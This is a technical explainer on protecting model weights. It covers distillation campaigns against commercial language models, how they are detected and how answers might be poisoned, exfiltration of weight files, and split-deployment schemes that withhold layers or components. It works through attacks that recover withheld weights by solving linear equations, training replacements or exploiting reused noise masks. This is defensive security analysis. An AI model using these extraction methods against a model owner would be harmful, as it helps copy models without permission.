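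US officials had already raised the charge with Chinese officials in July, at talks in Chengdu. According to a US official quoted by AsiaOne, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Distillation is legal and common, and Anthropic and Google both offer or use it. These companies are accused of doing it without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, and of using false accounts to do it.

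The larger disagreement is about how much distillation achieved. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The advisory's evidence for the stronger view contains inconsistent dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. They could have contributed to later versions of V3, but then the stated period would be wrong. The agencies' claim that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, is better supported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation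 case that involved a model of that class.

Anthropic is also an interested party. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. That is no reason to doubt its counts of exchanges, which come from its own servers, but they measure how much a laboratory collected, not how much its model improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, and only the accused companies can do that.

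Several well-funded companies have set up thousands of false accounts to collect a model's outputs, and they didn't need its weights. Cloud hosting exposes a model to this kind of collection as much as any other deployment does, but the queries pass through the owner's servers, where the owner can look for them.

### Spotting a distiller

A single query rarely identifies a distiller. Anthropic describes a typical prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its findings on real data with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Such prompts become suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised bursts. The US agencies advise watching for new accounts that immediately use their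 full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate.

This kind of monitoring has had some success. Google says its systems recognised the campaign against Gemini's reasoning in real time and protected the full reasoning text. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

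Limits on each account are easier to get around. At its reported peak, Alibaba made 3 million exchanges a day from 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. With a cap of 100 a day, it would have needed 30,000 accounts to keep up that volume, which would have been inconvenient but possible. Anthropic found a single reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation traffic with the requests of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them, and spread their traffic over several providers so that none sees the whole pattern. The agencies therefore want model companies and cloud platforms to share what they detect.

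Queries used to copy a model are even harder to recognise when they are real conversations. Anthropic alleges, according to Internazionale, that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and kept the replies as training data. Such queries are as varied as ordinary use, so a detector that looks for repetitive prompts has little to find, though it can still check accounts, payments and network addresses. Carlini and colleagues also note that attackers who know about automatic detectors can often evade them.

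A small company can more easily spot unusual use from a single address because it knows what normal visitors do. Product A's visitors perhaps submit a few photographs each, so 5,000 from one address would stand out. But without payment details to compare, the owner cannot tell whether the same person is visiting from 50 addresses.

### Wrong answers on purpose

An owner who suspects distillation but cannot prove it might prefer to make the model's answers less useful for training instead of blocking the account. To do this, the US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. Google says its real-time defences can make a student model worse, but gives no figure for the effect. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards for the same purpose and intends them not to affect honest customers.

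For a classifier, the owner can poison the probabilities without changing the label. The toy network's server might return 0.50 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.05 for bird instead of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. A customer who only needs the label still gets "cat". A copy trained on the false probabilities will learn that this animal is almost as likely to be a dog, and may misplace the boundary between cats and dogs. An attacker can avoid this by training on labels alone, in which case the defence's only effect is that the attacker usually needs more queries.

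Another defence is to return false labels only for inputs unlike those the model was built for. Product A's server could estimate how much each image resembles an ordinary photograph and answer "teapot" or "bicycle" at random for images that look like coloured noise. This would hinder attackers who must generate artificial images. Attackers with real photographs would still get correct labels for all of them, so the defence works best against those who, as Shafran and colleagues found, were already in the worst position. For text, the live conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used would easily pass such a test.

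False answers are also easier to catch in some subjects than in others. A distiller can run a program or check the solution to an equation, and discard whatever fails. It can also ask the same question from two unconnected accounts and compare the replies. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies already use elaborate quality checks to detect countermeasures. Subtle errors in legal or medical advice would be harder to filter out, but an owner would have to be very sure that a user was a distiller before giving those.

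The main drawback of all these methods is that they can mistake honest customers for attackers. A customer whom the owner wrongly blocks will complain, and the owner can fix the error, but one who gets altered answers may never find out. Honest people also send unusual inputs. For example, a bank's face check may have had few faces like a particular customer's in its training data, and a deliberately false result could lock that customer out of their account. If the model's answers affect anyone's money or health, refusing to answer a suspicious query is better than altering the answer.

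### Stealing the file from the server

The discussion so far covers people who query the model through its public interface. An intruder or an employee may instead be able to read the weights from storage or the memory of the serving machines.

Recent attacks show how quickly an intruder can get that far. CyberScoop, summarising Anthropic's September report, describes a breach in which criminals used AI agents for nearly all of the work. In about 34 hours, they collected more than 2,100 access tokens, which are digital keys to online accounts, from over 40 organisations that used Microsoft's Azure cloud. In another case, an attacker used one developer's stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. The attacker could have copied a model stored there the same day.

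There is much less public evidence of anyone attacking leading models in this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on them during 2025 by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. It suggests that a rival who can buy access to a model has less need to break in, because that access can be used to copy some of the model's abilities. The 2026 distillation campaigns fit this explanation. They collected a great many answers and some written reasoning through the ordinary interface, without accessing the weights. However, a skilled intruder who copied the weights would try to leave no trace, so the lack of reported thefts is only moderately reassuring.

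An owner can slow the copying of a large model by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold its weights, because the model's answers take up far less space than the weights. Suppose a language model the size of product C runs in the cloud and produces 10 million tokens a day, or 40 MB of text at about four bytes per token. If the owner caps outgoing traffic at twice that amount, a thief can use the spare 40 MB a day and would need 400 days to copy the 16 GB file. Copying only the signs of the changes made by fine-tuning, which take up about 1 GB, would take 25 days.

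The same cap does little to protect a small model. If product A's server sends a million answers a day at 50 bytes each, the spare capacity under such a cap is 50 MB, and an intruder could copy out the whole classifier within a day. The owner has to rely on keeping intruders out and restricting who can read the model file.

A cap also works only if every route out of the machines goes through it. Backups, software updates and copies for testing are legitimate reasons to move large files, and engineers often want the weights on other machines for research. An employee with access to one of those copies can take it away on a portable drive. Renting servers adds a risk from the cloud provider's staff and perhaps from its other customers. Carlini and colleagues cite work in which an attacker running on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. The attack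 revealed the architecture and no weights, but it didn't require specially chosen queries or breaking into the owner's account.

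## Withholding the last layer

Hosting product A in the cloud means paying for all of its computation. Its owner could instead put every layer except the last on the web page and keep the last layer on a server, so that the file on the web page could not identify objects without the server. A visitor's browser would download 46 MB of the model's 50 MB and turn each photograph into a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. It would send those numbers, about 4 KB at two bytes each, to the server. The server would multiply them by the last layer's weights and return the answer, which takes very little computation.

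Product C's owner would withhold a table of about 1 GB, which the hospital's machine would need for every token. The hospital won't send data out, so the table would have to be kept inside a TEE on the hospital's machine. The attacker's position is much the same whether the table is in a TEE or on the owner's server, because in both cases a hidden state goes in and an answer comes out.

The withheld layer holds about 8% of product A's weights and under 7% of product C's. The owner is relying on the remaining weights being useless without it, so the protection depends on how hard that layer is to replace.

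### Solving for the withheld weights

The last layer is the easiest part of a network to work out from its inputs and outputs, because it only multiplies and adds. The logits are *z* = *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the hidden state, *W* the table of weights and *b* the list of biases. A customer of a cloud-hosted model sees at most *z*, but the client of a split model has also computed *h*, so only *W* and *b* are unknown.

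In the toy network, the measurements (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the hidden states (1, 2, 0), (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Suppose the server returns logits, and those for "cat" are 3, 1.5 and 1. If the three weights in the cat row are *u*, *v* and *w*, then

*u* + 2*v* = 3,
*u* + 0.5*v* = 1.5,
*v* + *w* = 1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *v* = 1, and then *u* = 1 and *w* = 0. This is the true cat row, (1, 1, 0). The same three queries return logits for dog and bird, which give the other two rows. A client that did not know the biases were zero would need a fourth query with measurements (0, 0), which produce the hidden state (0, 0, 0), so the logits equal the biases.

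In general, if a hidden state has *d* numbers, each class has *d* + 1 unknowns, which are *d* weights and a bias. Each query gives one equation per class, so the client needs *d* + 1 queries, however many classes there are. The hidden states must be affinely independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. To solve the equations, the client puts a 1 on top of each hidden state and makes these columns into a square matrix *H*, then makes the corresponding logits into the columns of a matrix *Z*. Multiplying *Z* by the inverse of *H*, as *ZH*⁻¹, gives the biases and weights.

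For product A, this takes 2,049 queries, which return 2,049,000 logits, one for each unknown weight and bias. Under the earlier limit of 100 photographs a day, one visitor would have a complete copy of the classifier in three weeks, which the owner's statement does not allow. If the whole model were in the cloud, the attack by Carlini and colleagues, which does not use the hidden states, would recover nothing from the same logits.

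Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues proved in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021) that hidden states drawn at random are independent with probability 1, so an attacker does not have to choose inputs carefully. Rounding errors can make the exact solution unstable, so they collected more queries than the minimum and took the least-squares solution, which has the smallest total squared error.

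They tested the method on BERT, a public language model, with a new classification layer on top. BERT-base has a hidden state of 768 numbers. On SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, 769 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on every test input. A smaller BERT with a hidden state of 512 numbers needed 513 queries. On MNLI, where the model classifies how two sentences are related, they reached 100% agreement with twice as many queries as numbers in the hidden state, or 1,536 for BERT-base.

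In those tests the owner had left BERT unchanged and trained only the new layer. When the owner also fine-tuned BERT, the attacker, who had only the public version, could approximate the hidden states but not compute them exactly. Agreement for BERT-base fell to 83% on SST-2 and 44% on MNLI, even with more queries. The client of a split model has the fine-tuned layers and can compute the hidden states exactly, so the 100% results apply to a split model however much the owner has fine-tuned it.

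Screening for suspicious inputs would not help the server much, because ordinary sentences worked as queries. In the harder tests with a fine-tuned BERT, they worked better than random strings of words when the researchers tested the copy on real sentences. Screening is even harder for a server that receives hidden states, because it cannot check whether a real input produced them. If a client sends the toy server the made-up hidden state (1, 0, 0), the server returns the first column of the withheld table as the logits.

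### Returning probabilities instead of logits

Returning probabilities does not prevent this, because the client can still calculate the differences between logits from them. The client can set the first class's weights to zero and solve for how much every other row differs from it. In the toy network, this gives (0, 0, 0) for cat, (1, −1, 1) for dog and (−2, −0.5, 2) for bird. For the hidden state (1, 2, 0), the logits are now 0, −1 and −3 instead of 3, 2 and 0. Each is lower by 3, which the softmax cancels, so the probabilities are unchanged. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues proved that this holds for every hidden state, so the copy behaves identically even though the client has not recovered the owner's exact weights.

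A softmax on top of a linear layer is multiclass logistic regression. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* how to recover such models by solving equations built from the probabilities they return. If an owner ships everything below the last layer, anyone trying to copy the deep network in effect only has to recover a logistic regression.

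The server could round the probabilities or add noise to them. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expected such defences to work against their method but did not test them. Noise that averages to zero would probably only delay a patient attacker, because a least-squares fit over many different inputs averages it out. Coarse rounding looks more promising for product A, because most of its 1,000 classes have a probability close to zero for any photograph. Rounding to two decimals would turn nearly all of these probabilities into exactly zero, which has no usable logarithm.

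### Returning only a label

If the server returns only "cat", the client learns that the cat logit is larger than the other two, but not by how much, so each answer gives the client inequalities instead of equations.

One label out of 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits of information. The last layer of product A takes up about 33 million bits, so a client needs at least 3.3 million labels to determine every bit of it, assuming the weights cannot be compressed. With logits, 2,049 queries were enough.

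A client who sees only labels can still find equations for the weights, but has to search for them. The label changes from cat to dog exactly where the two logits are equal, and each such point gives one equation for the difference between the two rows. The client can start with one hidden state labelled cat and another labelled dog, then repeatedly test the midpoint to halve the gap, which shrinks to about a millionth of its original size after 20 queries. Product A has about 2 million unknowns, so at 20 queries per equation this would take roughly 41 million queries. The client can't learn the overall scale of the weights this way, because doubling every logit changes no label, but a thief who only wants the same labels doesn't need the scale.

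A thief who will accept a close copy needs far fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models that returned only labels. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), their later methods needed up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations did. For product A that would be about 205,000 queries. One visitor limited to 100 photographs a day would need more than five years, but someone using 50 addresses would need about six weeks. The factor of 100 comes from much smaller models, so it is only a rough guide for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

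An attacker can also use the labels to train a replacement instead of solving for the withheld weights, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, where the exposed layers provided most of the replacement's performance. Returning only labels is still worth doing if customers don't need probabilities, because an attack that one person could finish in three weeks then takes some organisation. It doesn't protect against someone who gets a last layer elsewhere.

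### Getting a last layer without the server

A rival with labelled photographs can run them through product A's shipped layers, save the hidden states, and train a new last layer on those states. The training is logistic regression, which an ordinary computer can handle. The rival makes no queries, so the owner has nothing to detect or limit.

Schlögl and Böhme (2020) were building a defence in *eNNclave*, but their results show how little data it can take to replace the withheld layers. They trained new final layers for a public image network on 5,360 photographs of indoor scenes, 80 for each of 67 classes. The resulting network classified 57 to 60% of test photographs correctly, depending on the public weights used, compared with 1.5% for random guessing. Training the whole network on the same photographs improved accuracy by less than three percentage points.

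At 80 photographs per class, a rival would need 80,000 for product A, which would cost about $3,200 to label at the 4 cents each from the earlier CIFAR-10 example. A million labels at the same price would have cost the owner $40,000. The rival might manage with fewer than 80 per class, because the owner trained product A's shipped layers to separate exactly these classes, while the public network in the experiment had learned on other images. Under the owner's statement, imitation is acceptable only if it costs as much as labelling one's own photographs from the start. A rival who starts with the shipped layers would pay for far fewer labels, because those layers were already trained on the owner's.

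With a fine-tuned language model, the rival may not need to train anything. If product C's owner started from a public model and kept its vocabulary, the rival can attach the public model's last layer to the shipped layers. Many owners fine-tune by adding small sets of weights inside the earlier layers. If that is all they changed, the withheld layer is identical to the public one. If they changed the last layer too, the public one is still a good starting point for training. Product C's owner also wanted to protect the difference between its own weights and the public ones. Fine-tuning usually spreads that difference over many layers, so an owner who withholds only the last layer still ships most of it.

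Borrowing a public model's last layer is less useful for classifiers, since the rows won't match if the public model has different classes. Some products, including many face recognition systems, discard the last layer after training and measure how close the hidden state of a new photograph is to a stored one. If product B works this way, it has no last layer to withhold, and the shipped part is the complete product.

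### When the last layer is also the first

A language model begins by looking up each token in a table of input embeddings, which has one row of numbers per token. The last layer also has one row per token, usually of the same length as the rows in the input table, so some developers use a single table for both. In a model of product C's shape, this saves 524 million weights, or about 1 GB. But if the owner ships the input table of such a model, the last layer ships with it, and the client can read it directly from the file.

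The practice is most common in small models, where a second table would make up a large part of the total. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models share the table, as do Meta's Llama 3.2 text models with 1 and 3 billion weights, but Llama 3.1 with 8 billion does not. Among the standard (dense) models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, those with up to 4 billion weights share it, and those with 8 billion or more do not. An open model's published configuration file usually has a "tie_word_embeddings" setting that shows whether the table is shared. Since product C has 8 billion weights, it may well have separate tables, but its owner should check before designing a split around the last layer.

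Withholding the shared table would not solve the problem. The client needs a token's row before it can run the first layer, so the protected side would have to supply it. The client could save each row it received, and would have the whole table once all 128,000 tokens had appeared. The owner would have to give the model separate input and output tables and train them until they differed substantially, because an output table copied from the input table would start out identical to it.

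### When the shipped part is already public

Withholding the end of a network makes more sense if the rest contains nothing secret. In Schlögl and Böhme's design, the owner freezes a public feature extractor, the part of an image network that turns pixels into useful measurements, and trains only the final layers on the private data. The shipped weights therefore carry no information about that data, and an attacker who copies them gets only what was already public.

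Their scheme works offline because the confidential layers run inside a TEE on the client's own computer. The client gets back only a label. One of their examples is a company that puts face recognition for its employees on laptops and worries about what a thief could learn from a stolen one. Another is a firm that sells spam filters to customers who do not want to send it their email.

For the indoor scenes, the public part had 14 million weights and the confidential part 5 million. Freezing the public part lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 57.1% with one set of public weights, and from 62.9% to 60.1% with another. In a second test, the model predicted from the text of a review how many stars the customer had given a CD or record. With 800 reviews for training, freezing the lower layers lowered accuracy from 48.5% to 47.0%. Classifying one photograph took 1.3 seconds with protection and 0.074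 seconds without it. Starting the TEE took 0.78 of the 1.3 seconds, so a program that kept it open would need about half a second per photograph.

Freezing the lower layers can reduce accuracy much more than this. In the BERT tests by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, the frozen BERT-base model scored 75% on SST-2 and the fine-tuned one 91%. On MNLI, where guessing would score about 33%, they scored 43% and 83%. These figures probably overstate the loss, because the researchers trained the frozen model's new layer for only three passes over the data, at a low learning rate normally used for fine-tuning. Schlögl and Böhme also withheld several layers, which could make up for some of what the frozen part had not learned. An owner should measure the loss on its own task before accepting this design.

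The extra layers also make the withheld part harder to extract. The client sees only labels, and the non-linear steps between the layers prevent it from finding the weights by solving one set of linear equations. Schlögl and Böhme did not test attacks on their scheme, and left to future work the question of what an attacker gains from knowing part of the model. The BERT experiments, published the next year, partly answer this question by showing that a frozen public model with a single private layer on top is very easy to copy if the interface returns probabilities.

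Even if nobody can extract the confidential layers, a rival with similar labelled data can train its own. The confidential layers are therefore worth about as much as the data used to train them. That may be a lot if the data are confidential records or photographs of a company's employees, but it would be much less for the 5,360 indoor photographs, which come from a public collection.

Product A's owner could adopt this design by replacing the lower layers with a public network and training a new classifier on top. The web page would then expose nothing valuable, though the classifier would probably become less accurate. If the classifier ran on a server, the owner should withhold more than one layer and return only labels.

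### Rebuilding the top of a large language model

A language model's last layer sits on top of a stack of decoder layers, each containing several tables of weights with non-linear steps between them. An owner could withhold one of these decoder layers as well for more protection. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* by hiding the last decoder layer, and concluded that an attacker could use distillation to build a "functionally equivalent replica" of the model.

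The attacker knows the architecture of the hidden layer but not its weights. The attacker replaces it with a layer of random weights, then trains the model on 51,000 questions paired with the original model's answers. Half of the questions come from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and half from the training material for MMLU. In the main test, the attacker trains the exposed layers along with the replacement.

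Huang and colleagues measured success by dividing the copy's score on each test by the original's. The table gives these ratios as percentages for four open models that stood in for the secret model. The last row is for an attacker who has none of the weights and must train the whole architecture starting from random ones.

| Test | Llama 2-70B | Llama 2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
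| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 99.3 | 99.1 | 92.2 | 99.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 96.7 | 110 | 81.7 | 99.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.6 | 78.6 | 31.1 | 86.2 |
| Programming (MBPP and HumanEval) | 58.6 | 90.9 | 40.2 | 91.1 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 72.3 | 73.8 | 38.7 | 68.9 |
| Average over all tests | 77.9 | 86.5 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| Average with every layer hidden | 22.8 | 25.9 | 22.8 | 22.4 |

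Other ways of training gave similar results. On Llama 2-70B, training only the replacement layer reached 78.1%, and training it to reproduce the hidden layer's output directly reached 77.4%. In a separate test on that model, the copy still reached 74.9% with the last two decoder layers hidden instead of one. Increasing the training data to 500,000 examples raised the average for Llama 2-7B from 86.5% to 96.9%.

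The structure of these models probably explains much of this. A decoder layer adds its result to the hidden state it receives and passes on the sum. The withheld layer's output therefore still contains most of what the earlier layers computed, and the replacement only has to learn one last correction.

"Functionally equivalent" is too strong for the results in the table. The Mistral copy kept less than a third of the original's score in mathematics, and the Llama 2-70B copy lost more than 40% in programming. The averages also overstate how close the copies come to the originals, because several of the tests are multiple choice and a model that guesses still gets a good share of the original's score. The four copies recovered between 66 and 86% of the difference between the score with every layer hidden and the original's score. The 110% on MMLU doesn't mean the copy of Llama 2-7B was a better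 model in general, since half of its training questions came from material for that test.

The comparison with a fully hidden model also overstates the benefit of hiding everything. Training a large language model from random weights on 51,000 examples achieves almost nothing, and the copies made this way scored at or near zero in mathematics and programming. A real attacker would start from a good public model, which would raise the scores in the bottom row considerably. The exposed layers would therefore add less than the table suggests.

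Neither problem makes the last decoder layer a good one to withhold. A thief who takes the other 79 layers of Llama 2-70B and trains a replacement for the last has a model nearly as good as the original on many tasks, and can improve it with more data. Huang and colleagues recommend withholding layers near the input instead.

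## Withholding other parts of the model

Huang and colleagues withhold the bottom of a language model in a design they call SOLID. The basic reason is that an error in a replacement for the first decoder layer passes through all the others, which the owner trained on correct hidden states. A replacement for the last decoder layer can be slightly wrong without doing much harm, because only the final scores come after it. If each layer enlarged an error by 20%, a 1% error after the first layer of a 32-layer model would grow to about 285% at the output, while a 1% error just before the last layer would grow to 1.2%. Real layers don't enlarge errors at a constant rate.

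### The transition layer

The theory behind SOLID concerns a transformer (the type of network used in most language models) with *L* layers. The owner withholds only layer *αL*, so *α* is 0.25 for layer 8 of 32. The attacker has exact copies of all the other layers and finds weights for the missing one by a random process, such as ordinary training.

Huang and colleagues proved that there is a threshold *α*\* between 0 and 1. If the withheld layer lies below it, the copy's output almost certainly has rank one in the limit of infinite depth. The output has one row of numbers per token, and rank one means every row is a multiple of the same list, so the copy has lost nearly everything that distinguished one token from another. Above the threshold, some models avoid this collapse on at least some inputs, whatever weights the attacker uses. An earlier paper, *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs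 Against Grey-box Extractions*, also proved that an infinitely deep transformer has such a transition layer.

The proof uses a much simpler network, in which each layer has only attention (the step that mixes information between tokens) and a connection that adds the result to the layer's input. This network leaves out the feed-forward tables, which hold about 80% of the weights in a decoder layer of product C's shape. The proof also assumes infinite depth and a fixed upper limit on the size of the attention weights. A more serious problem is that the owner's training is a random process too, so the theorem seems to imply that the original model would also collapse. The theorem gives a reason to expect that a layer's position matters, but it doesn't guarantee this for a real model.

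The experiments are better evidence. When Huang and colleagues withheld a single layer of Llama 2-7B, copies reached only about 20% of the original's score if that layer came before the fourteenth, and more if it came later. In Phi-2, a smaller model, they withheld two layers at a time, and only the first pair gave good protection. An owner therefore has to measure where this protection weakens in its own model.

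### Choosing how many layers to withhold

Attacking every possible cut would take a lot of training, so SOLID uses a score called distillation difficulty, which takes less computation. The owner replaces the bottom *l* layers with random weights and, without training them, measures the model's average loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse. The justification is that training on a modest amount of data changes a very large network's weights only slightly, so the loss before training should predict the loss afterwards.

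The owner starts with one layer and adds more until the score reaches 95% of that of a model with random weights in every layer. For example, if the fully random model has a loss of 10, the owner stops at the first cut that gives a loss of at least 9.5. Huang and colleagues used 1,500 test examples and averaged over three sets of random weights.

For four models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights, the score predicted the results of actual attacks well, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98. The correlations are negative because a higher score means a worse copy. The score failed on OPT-350M, which has 350 million weights. For that model, the correlation was only −0.33 and the middle layers were the best to withhold.

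On Llama 2-70B, the method withheld the bottom two of 80 layers. The copy averaged 21.9% of the original's score, compared with 77.9% when the owner withheld only the last layer. Withholding the top two layers protected the model much less than withholding the bottom two. On Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, the method withheld one or two layers, and the copies averaged between 22.5% and 25.3%. All four results were within 1.5 percentage points of those for withholding the entire model. Increasing the attacker's training data from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the Llama 2-7B copy's score only from 25.3% to 25.8%. The owner has to withhold the complete layer, since withholding only one small table from the first layer left the copy at about 85%.

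Customers can still fine-tune the layers they hold. Across four models, the results were within 4% of those for fine-tuning every layer. However, withholding more layers than necessary makes fine-tuning less effective. When the owner of Llama 2-7B withheld five layers instead of one, the accuracy a customer could reach in mathematics fell from 29% to 21%.

These results depend on how the attacker replaces the withheld layers. In all of the tests, the replacement layers started from random weights. The client can collect plenty of training data, because it sees the withheld layer's output for any text it submits. A decoder layer of product C's shape has about 218 million weights, and the client receives 4,096 numbers per token, so it would need about 53,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, to collect as many numbers as there are unknown weights. The layer is non-linear, so the client cannot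 simply solve for the weights, and training directly on these outputs gave a copy of Llama 2-70B with only 22.4% of the original's score. The protection therefore depends on how hard the layer is to train, and a better training method or better starting weights could weaken it.

### Splitting every table by importance

The owner can also split a model within a layer. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of components, each a column multiplied by a row and by a singular value. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the components with the largest singular values on a trusted machine and shipping the rest.

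For example, a table with the rows (5, 3) and (3, 5) has singular values 8 and 2. The larger component is a table with the rows (4, 4) and (4, 4), and the smaller one has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The owner keeps the larger component and ships the smaller one. For the hidden state (2, 1), the withheld component gives (12, 12) and the shipped one gives (1, −1). Their sum is the correct result, (13, 11), which is far from the shipped component's output alone.

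The withheld part can be small. In a table with 4,096 rows and columns, 50 components take up 409,600 numbers, or 2.4% of the table's 16.8 million. Refael and colleagues found that, for some types of table, removing fewer than ten components from a single decoder layer ruined the model. Its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from about 10 to thousands. They also found that skipping decoder layers near the input did the most damage, in line with the SOLID experiments.

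Withholding only one component is unsafe. In the example, the shipped table contains only the direction (1, −1). Components are always at right angles to each other, so the missing one must lie along (1, 1), and an attacker only has to find its size, 8. Refael and colleagues therefore withhold more than one, but this only partly solves the problem, because the shipped table still shows which directions are missing. With 50 components withheld from a square table, an attacker who identified those directions would have to find 50 × 50, or 2,500, numbers instead of 409,600. Rounding partly obscures the missing directions. The owner could also disguise them by adding random amounts to the shipped part in those directions and subtracting the same amounts from the withheld part.

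Refael and colleagues tested whether a thief could repair the shipped part of Phi-2 by fine-tuning it on a public instruction dataset. The model did not recover when they shipped 92 to 97.5% of it and withheld 200 components from each split table. This is a fairly weak attack because it did not use the original model's answers or limit the search to the missing directions.

### Masking what crosses the network

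Both machines are needed to compute with each split table. The trusted machine sends the client a hidden state, the client multiplies it by the shipped part, and the trusted machine adds its own part and applies the non-linear step. If the client had the hidden states from before and after these steps, it could solve for the withheld part just as it could for a last layer. The trusted machine therefore adds a random mask to what it sends.

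Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and the mask is (5, 3). The client receives their sum, (7, 4), multiplies it by the shipped table and returns (3, −3). The trusted machine has already multiplied the mask by the same table to get (2, −2). It subtracts this from the client's result to get (1, −1), then adds its own (12, 12). The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. This makes every masked value equally likely, so the masked value reveals nothing about the hidden state to the client.

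The masking hides the hidden state only between consecutive split tables. When the next table is unsplit, the client has to process it alone, so the trusted machine sends the client the real hidden state. If the owner splits a single isolated table, the client can therefore see both its real input and its real output. Splitting every table in several consecutive decoder layers is safer.

Refael and colleagues simulated the overhead instead of measuring it. They estimated a total of 222 milliseconds, including 71 for sending data, with the trusted machine doing only 1.5% of the operations. But they counted the 35-millisecond network delay once, although the 70 split tables run one after another. Seventy exchanges would add about 2.5 seconds per token. They also assumed that the owner withholds only 50 components per table, fewer than in the versions that resisted fine-tuning.

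Masks also require a lot of computation, because each should be used only once. For each new mask, the trusted machine must multiply the mask by the shipped table, which is the same work it was meant to hand over to the client. It can do this work in advance, but it still has to do it. The operation counts in the simulation suggest a shortcut, in which the machine combines 50 noise vectors whose effects it has already computed.

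This shortcut is dangerous when the machine reuses the same vectors. Suppose every mask is a multiple of (1, 1, 0) and the hidden state is (2, 1, 4). A mask of (7, 7, 0) turns it into (9, 8, 4). The third number is unchanged, and the first two still differ by 1. With 50 fixed vectors and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the client could filter out the noise and keep almost all of the hidden state.

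In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) used this weakness to break a simulated version of a related design, which masks data passing between a TEE and a graphics processor. With ten stored vectors, they recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes. Storing more vectors only made the attack take proportionally longer. They say SLIP uses the same masking pattern, but they did not attack it. Generating fresh masks would stop the attack, but in their test it raised the wait for the first token from 3.6 to 187 seconds.

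In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) formalized SLIP, using uniformly random masks for every split table. They proved that a client that follows the rules learns nothing from the exchange beyond the model's input and output. They also added a check for clients that return false results in the hope of learning something from the reply. In the example, the trusted machine could choose the secret numbers (2, 3) and multiply them by the shipped table in advance, which gives (−1, 1). When the client returns (3, −3) for (7, 4), the machine compares 2 × 3 + 3 × (−3) with −1 × 7 + 1 × 4. Both are −3, so it accepts the result. If the client had returned (3, −2), the first sum would have been 0 and the machine would have rejected the result. With large random secret numbers, a false result has almost no chance of passing.

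The proof covers only the messages. It assumes that the shipped weights were already harmless, and Jain and colleagues call choosing components by singular value a heuristic.

### Computing on encrypted hidden states

SLIP's masks protect the owner from the client, but the trusted machine can still read the user's data. Homomorphic encryption protects the user by letting a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, if the client encrypts 2 and the server multiplies the encrypted number by a secret weight of 3, the client decrypts the answer as 6. The server can't read the input, but the client has both 2 and 6, so it can work out the weight.

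Zama, a company that develops this kind of encryption, used it to split the language model Phi-1.5. The server held one attention layer, with about 1% of the weights, and the client ran the rest. Encryption increased the size of a hidden state of 2,048 numbers from about 4 KB to 20 MB, and the server's reply was 60 MB. Each token took 2.5 seconds, 1.5 for the encrypted computation and 1 for sending data, compared with about 0.05 seconds when the whole model ran locally. Zama expected to make the encrypted data about 1,000 times smaller in later versions and to speed up the server with graphics processors.

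The server in this design only multiplies and adds, and the client decrypts the results. A client could therefore solve for the withheld tables, up to rounding error, with about 2,049 queries. At 2.5 seconds each, these would take less than an hour and a half. The server couldn't screen the queries, because it can't read them. The design protects the user's privacy well, but it gives the owner little more than a way to count tokens.

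In *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), the server shuffles its results before returning them to the client. The client can still apply ReLU because it acts on each number separately, and the server restores the order in the next round. The authors consider it practically infeasible to reconstruct the weights from the shuffled numbers. That is weaker than a proof, since the client still sees all the values and chooses the inputs.

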